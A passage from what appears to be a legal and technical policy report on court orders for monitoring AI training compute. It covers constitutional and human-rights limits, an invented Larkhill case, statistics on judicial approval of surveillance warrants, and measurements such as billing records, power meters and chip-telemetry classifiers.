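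Even a two-day wait for a hearing matters at a site as fast as Abilene. The Court suggested a solution in *Patel* when it said that police who feared tampering could guard a hotel's register until the hearing. A compute order could similarly require the provider to save its readings immediately but deliver them only after any quick challenge had failed, which would delay the authority's warning by two days without losing any data.

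Agencies already obtain a lot of private material by subpoena. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, regularly seeks emails and private text messages this way, according to Just Security. The Fourth Amendment would give those messages its strongest protection if officials searched for them directly. But the Supreme Court has rejected the view that a demand for documents can never be a search, so basing a compute law on the widest current use of subpoenas would be risky.

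The table gives a cautious reading of these cases. No court appears to have tested any of the rows on AI computing.

| Information demanded | Is it a search? | Approval likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used, from a provider | Probably not of the developer, but the provider may object for itself | Order or subpoena with precompliance review |
| New, very detailed hardware readings, from a provider | Unsettled | A warrant would be safest |
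| Code, training data, weights or users' messages, from a provider | Almost certainly | Warrant based on probable cause |
| Usage records from a developer's own cluster | Probably | Administrative warrant, or subpoena with precompliance review |

### Tracking boats and lorries

Two federal appeals courts have considered rules requiring businesses to install tracking devices. Such rules resemble compute monitoring more closely than inspections do, because the devices keep reporting after officials have left.

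In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit struck down a rule requiring charter boat owners in the Gulf of Mexico to fit a device that sent the boat's GPS location to the government, even when the boat wasn't on a fishing trip. The judges held that Congress hadn't authorised the requirement and that the department hadn't properly addressed the owners' privacy concerns. They also thought the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment, but they didn't need to decide that question.

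The Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2016). Lorry drivers had challenged a rule replacing paper logs with electronic devices that connect to the engine and automatically record driving time and the vehicle's location. The court didn't decide whether this was a search, but held that the rule would be reasonable even if it was, because trucking was a closely regulated industry and the devices helped to enforce limits on driving hours.

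Congress had expressly ordered electronic logs for lorries, whereas the department relied on broad powers in a fisheries law to justify tracking boats. A compute law should therefore explicitly authorise continuous readings. Lorry drivers had also been required to record their hours for decades, so the new device mainly made an existing record harder to falsify. The case for a compute law would likewise be stronger if developers already had to keep training logs that the readings could check.

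The amount of irrelevant data that monitoring collects also matters. The boat trackers kept reporting when owners used their vessels for personal trips. A compute feed that covered a developer's customer service chatbots as well as its training runs would have a similar weakness. In other respects compute monitoring is less intrusive, because chips in a data centre don't reveal their owner's movements. The decision on lorries predates *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, so a court today might look more carefully at the location data.

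### When a provider searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment doesn't normally apply when a company looks through its customers' files for its own reasons. It does apply when the company acts as the government's agent, but the Supreme Court hasn't provided a clear test for deciding when that happens. Lu describes several tests that appeals courts use. Some ask whether the government knew about and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the authorities. Others also ask whether the government compelled the company to act.

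Most of the case law concerns images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they discover them, but not to search for them. In a 2020 case also called *United States v. Miller*, the Sixth Circuit held that Google wasn't a government agent when it chose to scan users' files. Courts reached similar conclusions about Facebook and Microsoft, which had business reasons for keeping the images off their services.

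Under this reasoning, a law could probably require Oracle to report a very large training run it already knew about without making Oracle a government agent. If the law made Oracle examine every customer's files to find dangerous models, Oracle would be searching on the government's behalf. Lu notes that providers' rules already ban some malicious uses, which might give them a business reason to investigate. But there is no public sign that providers inspect the models their customers train, so it would be hard to argue that a law requiring inspection merely continued an existing practice.

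Under a monitoring order, a provider would be collecting data for the government. Gorsuch treated Google as acting for the government because the police had compelled it to go through Chatrie's data. A court would still have to decide whether the Fourth Amendment protected the data and whether the judge who issued the order had applied the right standard. An order for chip-hours might pass this test easily, but officials couldn't avoid needing a warrant by having Oracle's engineers open a developer's files.

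Automatic warnings raise a further problem. A provider might use a *workload classifier*, a program that infers from telemetry what kind of computing a chip is doing. If the program marks a customer's job as suspicious, the provider might alert the authorities without any employee looking at the job's files. Courts disagree about what officials could do next. According to Lu, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits have found that officials went too far by opening material that no employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have been more willing to treat a reliable automatic match as if the company had already viewed the material.

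Those two courts considered programs that recognised copies of known illegal images. A workload classifier's output is much less certain. Its warning might help persuade a judge that there was probable cause, but it would be a poor substitute for a warrant.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, so companies sometimes challenge reporting duties as *compelled speech*. Lu applies *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising. The ruling allows the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, as long as they are reasonably related to the government's purpose and not too burdensome. She thinks a report giving the date of a training run and the computing power it used would probably meet this test.

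She is more doubtful about the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, under which providers would have reported models that could help malicious cyber activity. Whether a model is dangerous is partly a matter of judgement, and a provider that can't see inside an encrypted model has little basis for an opinion. A court might then apply a much stricter test. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), when it found that the social media company X was likely to win its challenge to the parts of a California law that required companies to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A compute order should therefore require a report of how many chips ran and leave the authority to judge whether the model was dangerous.

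xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has brought a more recent challenge to a different California law, AB 2013. This law requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI argues that it compels speech and destroys the value of trade secrets. A federal judge appears to have refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, and it is unclear how far any appeal has got. Anyone relying on the case should check the court's records. Even a final ruling would be only partly relevant, because AB 2013 requires publication and a monitoring order would send figures confidentially to an authority.

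#### Orders to build decryption tools

An order for a customer's files might require the provider to write new software, because the provider may not be able to read them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers keep their own encryption keys. They also offer *confidential computing*, which uses special hardware to hide data from the provider even while the chips are working on it. Google made a comparable change to Location History in July 2025 by moving the data from its servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*.

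In 2016, a federal judge ordered Apple to help the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) get into an iPhone that a gunman had used. Apple objected that writing software to bypass its own security would be compelled speech. The FBI then got into the phone another way, so the courts never fully resolved the question.

Lu argues that making compute providers build decryption tools would probably be compelled speech. Courts have held that computer code can express ideas, and these providers have publicly promised to protect customers' data. Building tools that give the government access to that data would force them to contradict their promise. She thinks a court would strike down a general backdoor because it would expose every customer to find a few dangerous models.

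This argument is weaker than the one she makes about searches. The best-known decision treating encryption code as speech was later withdrawn, and many courts distinguish code that expresses an idea from code that only performs a task. If every order to write software compelled speech, even an order to write a short program for counting chip-hours would raise a constitutional problem, which seems unlikely. An order to unlock one suspect's files would also be easier to defend than an order to build a permanent backdoor.

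A compute law can avoid most of this uncertainty by barring orders that require a provider to decrypt customers' data or weaken its security. The authority would lose some evidence about what a model was for but could still measure how much computing the developer used.

### Article 8 and business premises

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights has extended parts of this protection to companies. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), it found that French competition officials had violated the rights of construction companies by searching their offices and seizing documents without a judge's prior approval. However, the court accepted that governments may have more freedom to interfere with business premises than with homes.

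Any interference must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it. Much depends on the safeguards. In *Bernh Larsen Holding AS v. Norway* (2013), tax inspectors asked one of three companies that shared a server for a copy of everything on it, including the other two companies' data. The court found no violation, partly because the companies could challenge the demand and the authorities kept the copy sealed during the challenge.

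That case is relevant to data centres such as Colossus 2, where an order aimed at one developer could expose information about others. European law wouldn't automatically forbid such an order, but the authority would need to explain why it couldn't ask for less and how it would protect the other users. A UK compute order with a judge's approval, a named cluster and a fixed end date would start from a strong position. Secrecy would probably be the hardest part to justify, because a developer that never learns about an order can't challenge it.

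## Writing the test a judge must apply

A judge should make a compute monitoring order only if there is reasonable suspicion that a developer has broken a duty tied to training compute, and only if a smaller demand would not settle the matter. No law in force appears to contain this test, but most of its parts already exist in laws on bank accounts, wiretaps and inspections. Those laws set such different standards that the same evidence can satisfy one and fail another.

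### An invented case

In this invented example, a country requires developers to notify its AI regulator before a model passes 10^26 FLOP, and punishes failure to do so with a civil fine. Larkhill, a developer, has sent no notice. Its compute provider, Denby, has billed it for 60,000 H100s over the past 50 days, and the rental has 40 days left. The regulator sees the bills during a routine check on large customers.

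At 40% utilisation, the chips would have performed about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold. At 35%, the total would have been 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and Larkhill would have had nothing to report. The bills show neither the utilisation nor how many models Larkhill trained. If it split the computation equally between two models, each would have taken about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, about half the threshold.

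### Who applies and who must respond

The regulator is the natural applicant, because it knows which developers have sent notices and should be able to do the arithmetic. South Africa provides a precedent, since its Financial Intelligence Centre can apply for an order to monitor a customer's transactions, according to Acts Online's *Monitoring orders* (2001). A compute law could also let the police apply when they suspect a crime. A senior official who isn't running the investigation should approve any application before it is made.

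Denby should be the respondent, because it has the records and no obvious reason to protect Larkhill. The application should disclose any financial ties between the two companies, since a provider that Larkhill partly owned would be a much less independent source. If Larkhill owned the cluster, the regulator would have to name Larkhill as the respondent and explain how it planned to check the readings.

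### Three grounds for an order

The UK's terrorism law sets the lowest bar. Under Schedule 6A of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, the judge must be satisfied that the order is for a terrorist investigation, that tracing terrorist property is desirable for that investigation, and that the order will make the investigation more effective. The officer doesn't have to show that the account holder has done anything wrong. This makes some sense for terrorist money, which can pass through the account of an innocent relative or charity.

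If a compute law copied this test, the regulator would meet it with the bills alone, because Denby's readings would plainly help. But it could also meet the test for a rival of Larkhill's that nobody suspected, by arguing that the rival's readings would show what utilisation is normal. A test based only on usefulness puts almost no limit on whom the regulator can monitor.

Australian law requires suspicion of a serious offence. Under the Australian Capital Territory's 1991 Act, the judge needed reasonable grounds to suspect that the account holder had committed or was about to commit such an offence, was involved in one, or had benefited from one. A compute law could usefully include "about to", which would let a judge act before a training run crossed a threshold. Including people who benefit would also cover a company that took over a model that someone else had trained illegally.

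Larkhill's case would fail this test however strong the evidence, because its suspected breach carries only a civil fine. The *Proceeds of Crime Regulations 2019* (2019) list offences that count as serious under Australian federal law, taken from the Copyright Act, the Criminal Code and an Act on the national crime commission. None of these is an AI law. Saint Lucia's version, from its Attorney General's Chambers, requires only "criminal conduct", but a civil breach wouldn't satisfy that either. Parliament could turn failure to notify into a serious crime, though it would be odd to threaten people with prison mainly to allow monitoring.

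Under a US-style inspection plan, the judge would ask whether the regulator had chosen Larkhill fairly. If the plan was to inspect ten clusters a year by lottery and Larkhill's wasn't drawn, the plan would give no ground for an order, even though Larkhill was the only developer under suspicion. *Barlow's* also lets US inspectors rely on specific evidence of an existing violation, and the bills might be enough.

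The plan could instead use a numerical trigger. For example, it might cover every developer whose bills implied more than 8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Larkhill would then qualify automatically, and the regulator would have to prove only that it had adopted the plan beforehand and applied it to every developer above that figure. This would be fair and predictable, but developers could learn the trigger and divide their rentals among several providers to stay below it.

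#### The UK's other test

Section 371 of the Proceeds of Crime Act, in *Part 8 Investigations*, is a better starting point than any of these. It requires reasonable grounds to suspect the person under investigation, though not always of a crime. In a civil recovery case, for instance, it is enough to suspect that the person holds property the state can recover. The section also requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information is likely to be of substantial value to the investigation and that providing it is in the public interest.

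| Ground, adapted to compute | Would the bills meet it? | Main evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (UK Schedule 6A) | Yes | Very little |
| Suspicion of a serious offence (Australia) | No | A serious offence for Larkhill to have committed |
| Neutral inspection plan (US) | Only if the plan covers Larkhill | A plan adopted earlier and applied evenly |
| Suspicion of a breach, substantial value and public interest (UK section 371) | Perhaps, but only just | Utilisation, and whether there was one model |

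An illustrative test, which is not law anywhere, could build on section 371 like this:

> A judge may make a monitoring order only if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the subject has broken, or is about to break, a legal duty that depends on training compute. The judge must also be satisfied that the information is likely to be of substantial value to the investigation, that no less intrusive demand would be enough, and that the benefit of the order outweighs the harm it would cause.

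### What the application should contain

The regulator should present its evidence under oath and show its calculation, including the assumptions. A single figure of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP would mislead a judge who didn't know it depended on an assumed utilisation. The regulator should give a range and explain that Larkhill crossed the threshold only if utilisation was above about 39% and all the computing went into one model.

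In England, someone who applies without the other side present must also tell the judge about facts that weaken the application. A compute law should include the same duty. Here the regulator would have to say that it didn't yet know:

- the average utilisation over the 50 days
- how many of the chips were training a model, and how many models there were
- whether Larkhill used 8-bit numbers, which could double the total
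- what computing Larkhill had rented from other providers

The regulator might be able to answer the first question from Denby's logs, and part of the second if Denby can see how Larkhill groups its jobs. Larkhill may be the only company that can answer the rest. The regulator should also confirm that it has searched its own files, because a misplaced email could end the case.

The judge shouldn't demand proof of all this before making an order, since the regulator wants the order partly to find out. But if the bills are the only evidence, a modest change in one assumption would clear Larkhill. One more piece of evidence, such as a statement from Denby's engineers that the chips usually ran above 45%, would make the suspicion much stronger.

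### Trying a smaller demand first

An order is *necessary* if the authority needs the information for a lawful purpose and can't reasonably get it with a less intrusive demand. It is *proportionate* if the benefit justifies the harm. An order can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a reading from every chip every second might be the only way to learn exactly how Larkhill trains its models, but the intrusion would be far too great for a case about a late notice.

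Necessity is the biggest weakness in the regulator's case. The suspected breach happened during the past 50 days, so a production order for Denby's logs could resolve it without live data. The regulator would need a further reason to monitor the 40 days left on the rental. It might have one if Larkhill was still training the same model and a second duty, such as an outside safety test, applied at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run would reach that figure about 23 days later. A daily total for the remaining 40 days would then be proportionate, but 90 days of detailed readings would not.

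A strict duty to try smaller demands first could defeat the purpose of an order. The simplest step is to ask Larkhill how much computing it has used, but a dishonest developer could respond by moving the run elsewhere. US wiretap law addresses a similar problem by letting applicants explain why other methods would probably fail or be too dangerous, instead of making them try everything. A compute law could do the same, but the explanation should be specific to the case. Mondaq's *Understanding and defending against the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* explains that Australian courts must find a risk that money will move before they freeze an account. The regulator should similarly have to give a reason to think that Larkhill would move or hide its run, such as a second cluster it had recently reserved.

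The regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by first getting Denby's logs, which are less intrusive than a live feed. A temporary secrecy duty could stop Denby from warning its customer. If the logs showed 30% utilisation, the regulator could drop the case without monitoring Larkhill live.

### Urgent orders

Some runs progress too quickly for an ordinary application. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act, officials can start using an urgent warrant before a judge approves it, and the judge then has three working days to decide. A weekend can extend that to five days, in which a run on the whole Abilene site could pass 10^26 FLOP. The 48-hour limit for emergency pen registers in the United States would suit compute monitoring better.

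UK experience gives some reassurance that officials won't call everything urgent. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees the use of covert powers by about 600 public authorities. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records only seven urgent cases among 1,187 law enforcement authorisations for covert human sources, such as informants. But it also records that authorities put a growing number of requests for communications data in a category meant for urgent needs, which put pressure on IPCO's staff. Applicants tend to use such a label more often when it gets them a faster answer and has no drawback for them.

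An urgent order should therefore let officials save data but not see it, like the preservation orders suggested earlier for newly discovered providers. If the judge refused the application, Denby would delete its sealed readings. Sealing also protects the judge's decision from hindsight, because it is hard to reject a weak application after the readings have revealed a huge run.

Officials should wait for a judge's decision before opening the readings unless they have evidence of serious and immediate danger. The regulator has no such evidence in Larkhill's case. At most, it could justify an urgent preservation order if Denby was about to delete its logs.

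### Does a judge's approval restrain officials?

Judges rarely refuse applications to use surveillance powers. In the UK, many of the most intrusive warrants need approval from judicial commissioners, who are current or former senior judges. They refused 13 applications in 2024. Eight of these were for equipment interference, which includes hacking into a device, and three were to keep material covered by legal privilege. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes the small number of refusals in 2023 as consistent with earlier years.

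US judges have refused even fewer wiretaps. EPIC's *Title III Wiretap Orders* records 11 refusals in the ten years to 2018, or about one for every 3,000 applications. The commentary in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* gives 1,735 approvals but no number of refusals. Approvals fell by 24% from the year before. The Drug Enforcement Administration alone reported 741 fewer wiretaps, because it had cleared a backlog in 2024, so the fall doesn't show that judges became stricter.

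How officials count applications can greatly change the results. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) published two sets of figures for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves spying inside the United States. One set covers final applications, while the other starts with the drafts that the government normally has to submit at least seven days earlier.

| Applications | Number decided | Result | Source |
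|---|---|---|---|
| UK judicial commissioners, 2024 | About 7,200 | 13 refused | IPCO |
| US wiretaps, 2009 to 2018 | 32,904 | 11 refused | EPIC |
| US intelligence court, 2025, final applications for electronic surveillance | 250 | None refused, 8 changed | U.S. Department of Justice |
| US intelligence court, 2025, proposed applications | 257 | 3 refused, 15 refused in part, 82 changed | U.S. Department of Justice |

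The UK total in the table leaves out the hundreds of thousands of authorisations that judicial commissioners had no chance to refuse. Comparing the 13 refusals with all 363,656 authorisations that year would make the commissioners look far more lenient than they were.

The intelligence court's judges had most of their influence before the government filed the final version of an application. They changed 3% of applications in the court's final figures, but changed or refused 39%, at least in part, in the figures for drafts. The UK commissioners also asked for more information in 93 cases, and in most of them the applicant supplied enough or revised the application.

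A low refusal rate can be a sign of careful applications, because officials have little reason to spend days on a request they expect to lose, and their own lawyers may stop the weakest ones. But the rate would also be low if judges signed whatever they received, so the rate alone can't distinguish careful applications from weak scrutiny by judges.

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used timestamps from Utah's electronic warrant system to study more than 33,000 applications for search warrants. Judges eventually approved 98% of them, and over 93% at the first attempt. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one in ten warrants within a minute. Review time rose by about one minute for every extra 600 words in an application, though most people need at least two minutes to read that much. The study concludes that judges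 probably didn't read many of the warrants carefully or in full.

Compute cases would be rare, so a judge would have more time for each, and a large company's lawyers might later examine the decision. Still, the Utah figures are a reason not to rely on a judge's signature alone. A compute law could require the judge to give short written reasons on each part of the test. Officials could also publish yearly counts that would be far more informative than the number of refusals: the drafts they withdrew, the orders that judges changed, the urgent requests and the cases in which the suspicion proved correct.

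### Choosing the judge and providing expert help

A judge who doesn't understand utilisation can't tell whether 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP is a measurement or a guess. One remedy is to give these cases to a few specialist judges. South Africa does something similar with bank monitoring orders, which are approved by a judge whom the justice minister has designated under the country's interception law. Specialists would learn what normal bills and logs look like and notice when the regulator changed its method between cases.

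Experience might also make judges less careful. In Utah, reviews were about 13 seconds shorter for each extra year a judge had served. de Figueiredo and colleagues can't tell whether experienced judges were more efficient or had become used to approving applications. They also found strong signs that officers timed some applications around shift changes to choose their judge. With only three or four compute judges, the regulator would soon know which was most likely to approve its applications, so the court should assign cases at random.

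An independent expert would help more directly. The UK commissioners can consult a Technology Advisory Panel, whose members come from universities, government and industry. By law, the panel advises on changing technology and on how to use investigatory powers while interfering less with privacy. In Larkhill's case, an expert could warn the judge about the missing utilisation figure and suggest a daily total instead of detailed readings.

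Independent experts may be hard to find, because many people who understand the largest clusters work for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. The court could keep a list of approved experts, publish their interests and pay them itself. It would need to recruit them in advance, since a search that began after an application arrived could take longer than a short training run. The expert should explain the evidence and leave the judge to decide whether it justifies an order.

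### Hearing the other side

Appointing an expert doesn't solve the problem of a one-sided hearing, because the expert's job is to explain the evidence, not to argue for Larkhill. The simplest answer is for the court to hear from the companies wherever possible. Denby should normally have a chance to object before it faces any penalty, and it may know about practical problems that the regulator has missed. Larkhill should have the same chance unless the regulator can show that a warning would lead it to hide or move the run.

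When the court must exclude Larkhill from a hearing, a security-cleared lawyer could argue on its behalf. Some British national-security cases use *special advocates*, who generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent once they have seen the secret evidence. The US intelligence court can appoint an outside lawyer or expert as an *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court. PolicyRisk's *Annual reports* explains that a yearly report to Congress must name those appointed and include any findings that an appointment wasn't appropriate. This requirement makes it harder for a court to stop appointing them without anyone noticing.

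Opposing counsel could point out that the bills are consistent with two smaller models, but they couldn't ask Larkhill whether it had trained two, so they couldn't find out. They could test the regulator's reasoning but would add few facts, and involving them would add cost and perhaps a day's delay.

A security-cleared lawyer is worth having when an application raises a new legal question, asks for unusually detailed readings or seeks to keep an order secret for a long time. For a routine request for daily chip-hours, a neutral expert and a judge with time to read the papers would probably be enough. Neither arrangement helps much if officials withhold documents. In 2023 the UK's foreign secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain assessments, and the commissioner didn't get them until September 2024. A compute law should let the judge demand the regulator's whole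 file and reject any application submitted without it.

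## Choosing which compute measurements to order

In most cases, a judge should order a daily count of the chip-hours and operations used by each large computing job, and the authority should check the count against the cluster's electricity use. (One chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.) Software can now recognise training from simple hardware readings, but this doesn't show that anyone has crossed a threshold, because frontier developers train models lawfully every day. Code and training data would reveal far more, but a case about the size of a training run rarely needs them.

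In the invented Larkhill case, Denby's bills showed that the developer had rented 60,000 H100s for 50 days, or 72 million chip-hours. The bills didn't show how heavily the developer had used the chips or how many models it had trained on them. The table lists the measurements that might provide this information, from least to most intrusive.

| Measurement | What it shows | Who holds it | How to check it | What it can't establish |
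|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and allocation records | Chips rented, and for how long | Compute provider | Payments and hardware inventory | How hard the chips worked, or on what |
| Site electricity | Roughly how much hardware was running | Site operator and electricity supplier | Separate meter on the incoming cable | Which job used the power |
| Chip telemetry | How busy each chip was, and probably what kind of work it did | Whoever runs the servers | Outside power meter | The size of a run, unless someone can link chips to jobs |
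| Network traffic volume | Which chips worked together | Whoever runs the network | Counts from both ends of each link | How many calculations the chips did |
| Training logs | Each run's purpose, model size and amount of data | Developer | Comparison with the provider's records | That the developer logged every run |
| Code or data | What the model learned from, and how | Developer | Repeating part of the training | Whether the finished model is dangerous |

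### Billing and allocation records

Compute providers already record which hardware each customer uses and for how long. Heim and colleagues, who interviewed providers and read their privacy policies, judge that customers would find these records very difficult or impossible to alter. Names, addresses and payment details are easier to fake, so billing records are better evidence of how much computing a customer rented than of who the customer was.

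Bills vary in precision. Providers may charge by the second or hour for chips rented on demand, but by the day or month for reserved chips. A reservation costs the same whether the chips run or sit idle, so the bill for a reservation gives only an upper limit on the computing done.

An upper limit can still clear a developer. If Larkhill had rented 10,000 H100s for 50 days, the chips could have performed at most 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP at their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, or about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Both totals are below 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator could drop the case without asking for anything more intrusive, unless it suspected that Larkhill had rented chips elsewhere.

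The regulator should ask for the chip counts, hours and speeds behind any total, because estimates can differ considerably. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the European Commission's figure for an H100's peak speed, the same number of chips running for the same time at the same utilisation would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

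### Checking the records against electricity

Electricity offers a rough check that doesn't depend on the provider's billing system. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s needs about 70 million chip-hours:

10^26 / (989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds) = 70 million chip-hours

70 million chip-hours × 1.4 kilowatts = 98 million kilowatt-hours, or 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

The 1.4 kilowatts is an assumed figure for the chip and its share of the server, network and cooling. At 1.2 kilowatts the run would use about 84 GWh, and at 1.6 about 112 GWh. An investigator should replace the assumption with a figure measured at the site while a known number of chips is busy.

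This check is good at finding unreported hardware. Suppose a site that contains only H100s used 98 GWh in a month, but its owner reported 35 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, those hours would account for 49 GWh, and the authority would have good reason to ask what had used the rest.

It wouldn't settle Larkhill's case. The 72 million chip-hours would use about 101 GWh, but the regulator needs to know whether utilisation was above or below 39%. Heim and colleagues point out that a chip's power use isn't proportional to its work. The difference in power use between 35% and 40% utilisation could easily be smaller than the uncertainty about power per chip.

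#### A faster meter

A power meter that takes several readings a second can show more than a monthly total. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. The cycle repeats about once a second.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that looks for this rhythm in a whole site's power use. In tests on simulated five-minute recordings, it found at least 96% of large training runs that were not disguised, while wrongly flagging 1% of recordings in which the main work was *inference*, meaning running a finished model to answer users. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second, so the rhythm would not show up in ordinary daily readings.

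Longer observation reduced the false alarms. When the researchers combined a full day's recordings, the program raised three in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. This is useful progress, because as of April Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. It isn't yet evidence about a real data centre. Published measurements support the simulation of training, but the researchers built the simulation of inference themselves and haven't checked it against a real site.

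An outsider could clamp a power meter to the incoming cable without trusting the developer's equipment. But the program detects a regular rhythm in power use, which large batches of inference could also produce. It also can't identify which of several runs produced a signal, or measure how large that run was. Kimpson and colleagues add that if the operator is uncooperative, total energy use only loosely bounds how much computing could have been done. For a compute order, electricity measurements are best used as a check on other records.

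### Recognising training from chip readings

Readings from the chips themselves give a closer view. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could use them to recognise machine-learning (ML) training. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, each taken about once a second:

- how busy the processor and the memory were (two readings)
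- how much memory was in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory (two readings)
- data sent to and received from the host computer (two readings)

None of these measurements reveals the model's weights, its training data or the developer's code, and collecting them didn't measurably slow the chips. The researchers cite a more detailed monitoring method that adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to a job's running time. No court should order monitoring that causes slowdowns like these on a working cluster.

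The researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers disguised almost half of the training runs.

The workload classifier was a *random forest*, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 400. It examined 30 seconds of readings at a time and decided whether the chip was training a model. The researchers tested it on runs that it hadn't learned from:

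| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Observations classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Training that the classifier recognised | 98.9% |
| Other work that it wrongly called training | 3.06% |
| Accuracy on the hardest disguised workloads | 43% to 87% |

The last row covers types of disguise that were new to the classifier and designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version of it. The classifier did much better on disguised training spread across several chips, recognising at least 99.6% of it even when the type of disguise was new. This result is more relevant because frontier training always uses many chips. Disguising a run also tends to slow it down or waste computing, which makes disguise less attractive for a very large model.

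The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was over 99% accurate on undisguised work. A regulator might therefore be able to use one classifier at many sites.

#### Limits of the experiment

No machine in the study had more than eight chips. The researchers expect larger clusters to leave equally clear signs because their chips have to communicate constantly, but they haven't tested that. The models they trained had at most 70 billion parameters, and many frontier models are much larger.

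The experiment tested only Nvidia chips released since 2020. An order for a site that used Google's or Amazon's own chips would need a new classifier built from similar readings. The experiment also left out some ordinary data-centre work, including inference for many users at once, which a chatbot company's chips do for much of the day. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that laboratory tests of classifiers tend to use more uniform software and data than real customers do.

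The results also depend on the readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can switch them off, change them or substitute readings from another job. This assumption is reasonable when a provider monitors a tenant, because the tenant normally controls only its own software, not the underlying machine, but a developer that owns its cluster controls both.

An outside meter can provide some protection against false readings from a chip. The researchers used a smart plug to measure a desktop computer's power use and compared it with the chip's own readings. For ordinary workloads, when the chip's readings rose by 100 watts, the power drawn at the wall rose by about 97 watts. The figures didn't match perfectly, because the rest of the computer also uses power, but it would be easy to spot a chip whose readings showed it idle while the meter showed heavy use.

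#### When most alarms are wrong

A false-positive rate of 3.06% sounds low, but it can produce far more false alarms than correct ones if training is rare. Take 10,000 half-minute observations from a site where only 1% are of training:

| What the chips were doing | Observations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 99 |
| Something else | 9,900 | 303 |
| Total | 10,000 | 402 |

Only 99 of the 402 alarms, about one in four, are correct. A regulator that applied for an order after every alarm would usually be investigating the wrong customer. Heim and colleagues had already cautioned that even a 5% error rate might be too high when the result is a report to a regulator.

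Repeating the observation helps if the mistakes are random, but much less if a harmless program looks like training, because that program will probably look like training all day. Before reporting anyone, the provider should examine a sample of alarms by hand and find out which customers keep causing them.

At a frontier developer, by contrast, about 97% of the alarms would be correct if half the observations were of training. But the regulator would learn from them only that the company was training AI models, which is lawful and already well known.

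A classifier is therefore most useful for checking that no training is happening at all, such as when a developer has promised to use a site only for inference. It couldn't have verified OpenAI's August pause, which covered only some of the company's training.

### Measuring each run

An order to enforce a compute threshold has to require a measurement of how much computing *each run* used. In the illustration below, Denby reports one day's work on Larkhill's 60,000 chips. The last column shows the results of the Commission's hardware formula.

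| Job | Chips | Chip-hours | Utilisation | FLOP that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First large job | 30,000 | 720,000 | 42% | 1.08 × 10^24 |
| Second large job | 20,000 | 480,000 | 38% | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| Answering users | 8,000 | 192,000 | 15% | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Idle or under repair | 2,000 | 48,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Whole cluster | 60,000 | 1,440,000 | 36% | 1.83 × 10^24 |

At these daily rates, the whole cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP on day 55, but the first job wouldn't pass it until day 93. A regulator who saw only the cluster's total might accuse Larkhill of an offence more than five weeks before it could have committed one.

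The utilisation column can be misread because Nvidia's standard measure is the share of *time* in which a processor was working, while the Commission's formula needs the share of *peak speed* that it achieved. A chip that works all day but often waits for data from memory could score close to 100% on the first measure and 35% on the second. A regulator that put the first figure into the formula would greatly overstate the size of the run.

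More suitable counters already exist on the H100, which according to Ansari can count floating-point operations, instructions and memory accesses. These counts would answer the biggest question in Larkhill's case, and might also show whether it had used 8-bit numbers. But the designers meant the counters for finding faults in software, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software could interfere with them. The readings are good evidence if an independent provider supplies them, but weaker if a developer is reporting on itself.

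The authority doesn't need all the raw readings. Nine readings a second from 100,000 chips would be about 78 billion a day. The provider could keep those on site, add them up and send one line for each job. In the United States, that would also avoid much of the constitutional uncertainty about very detailed hardware readings.

#### Using network traffic to identify a run

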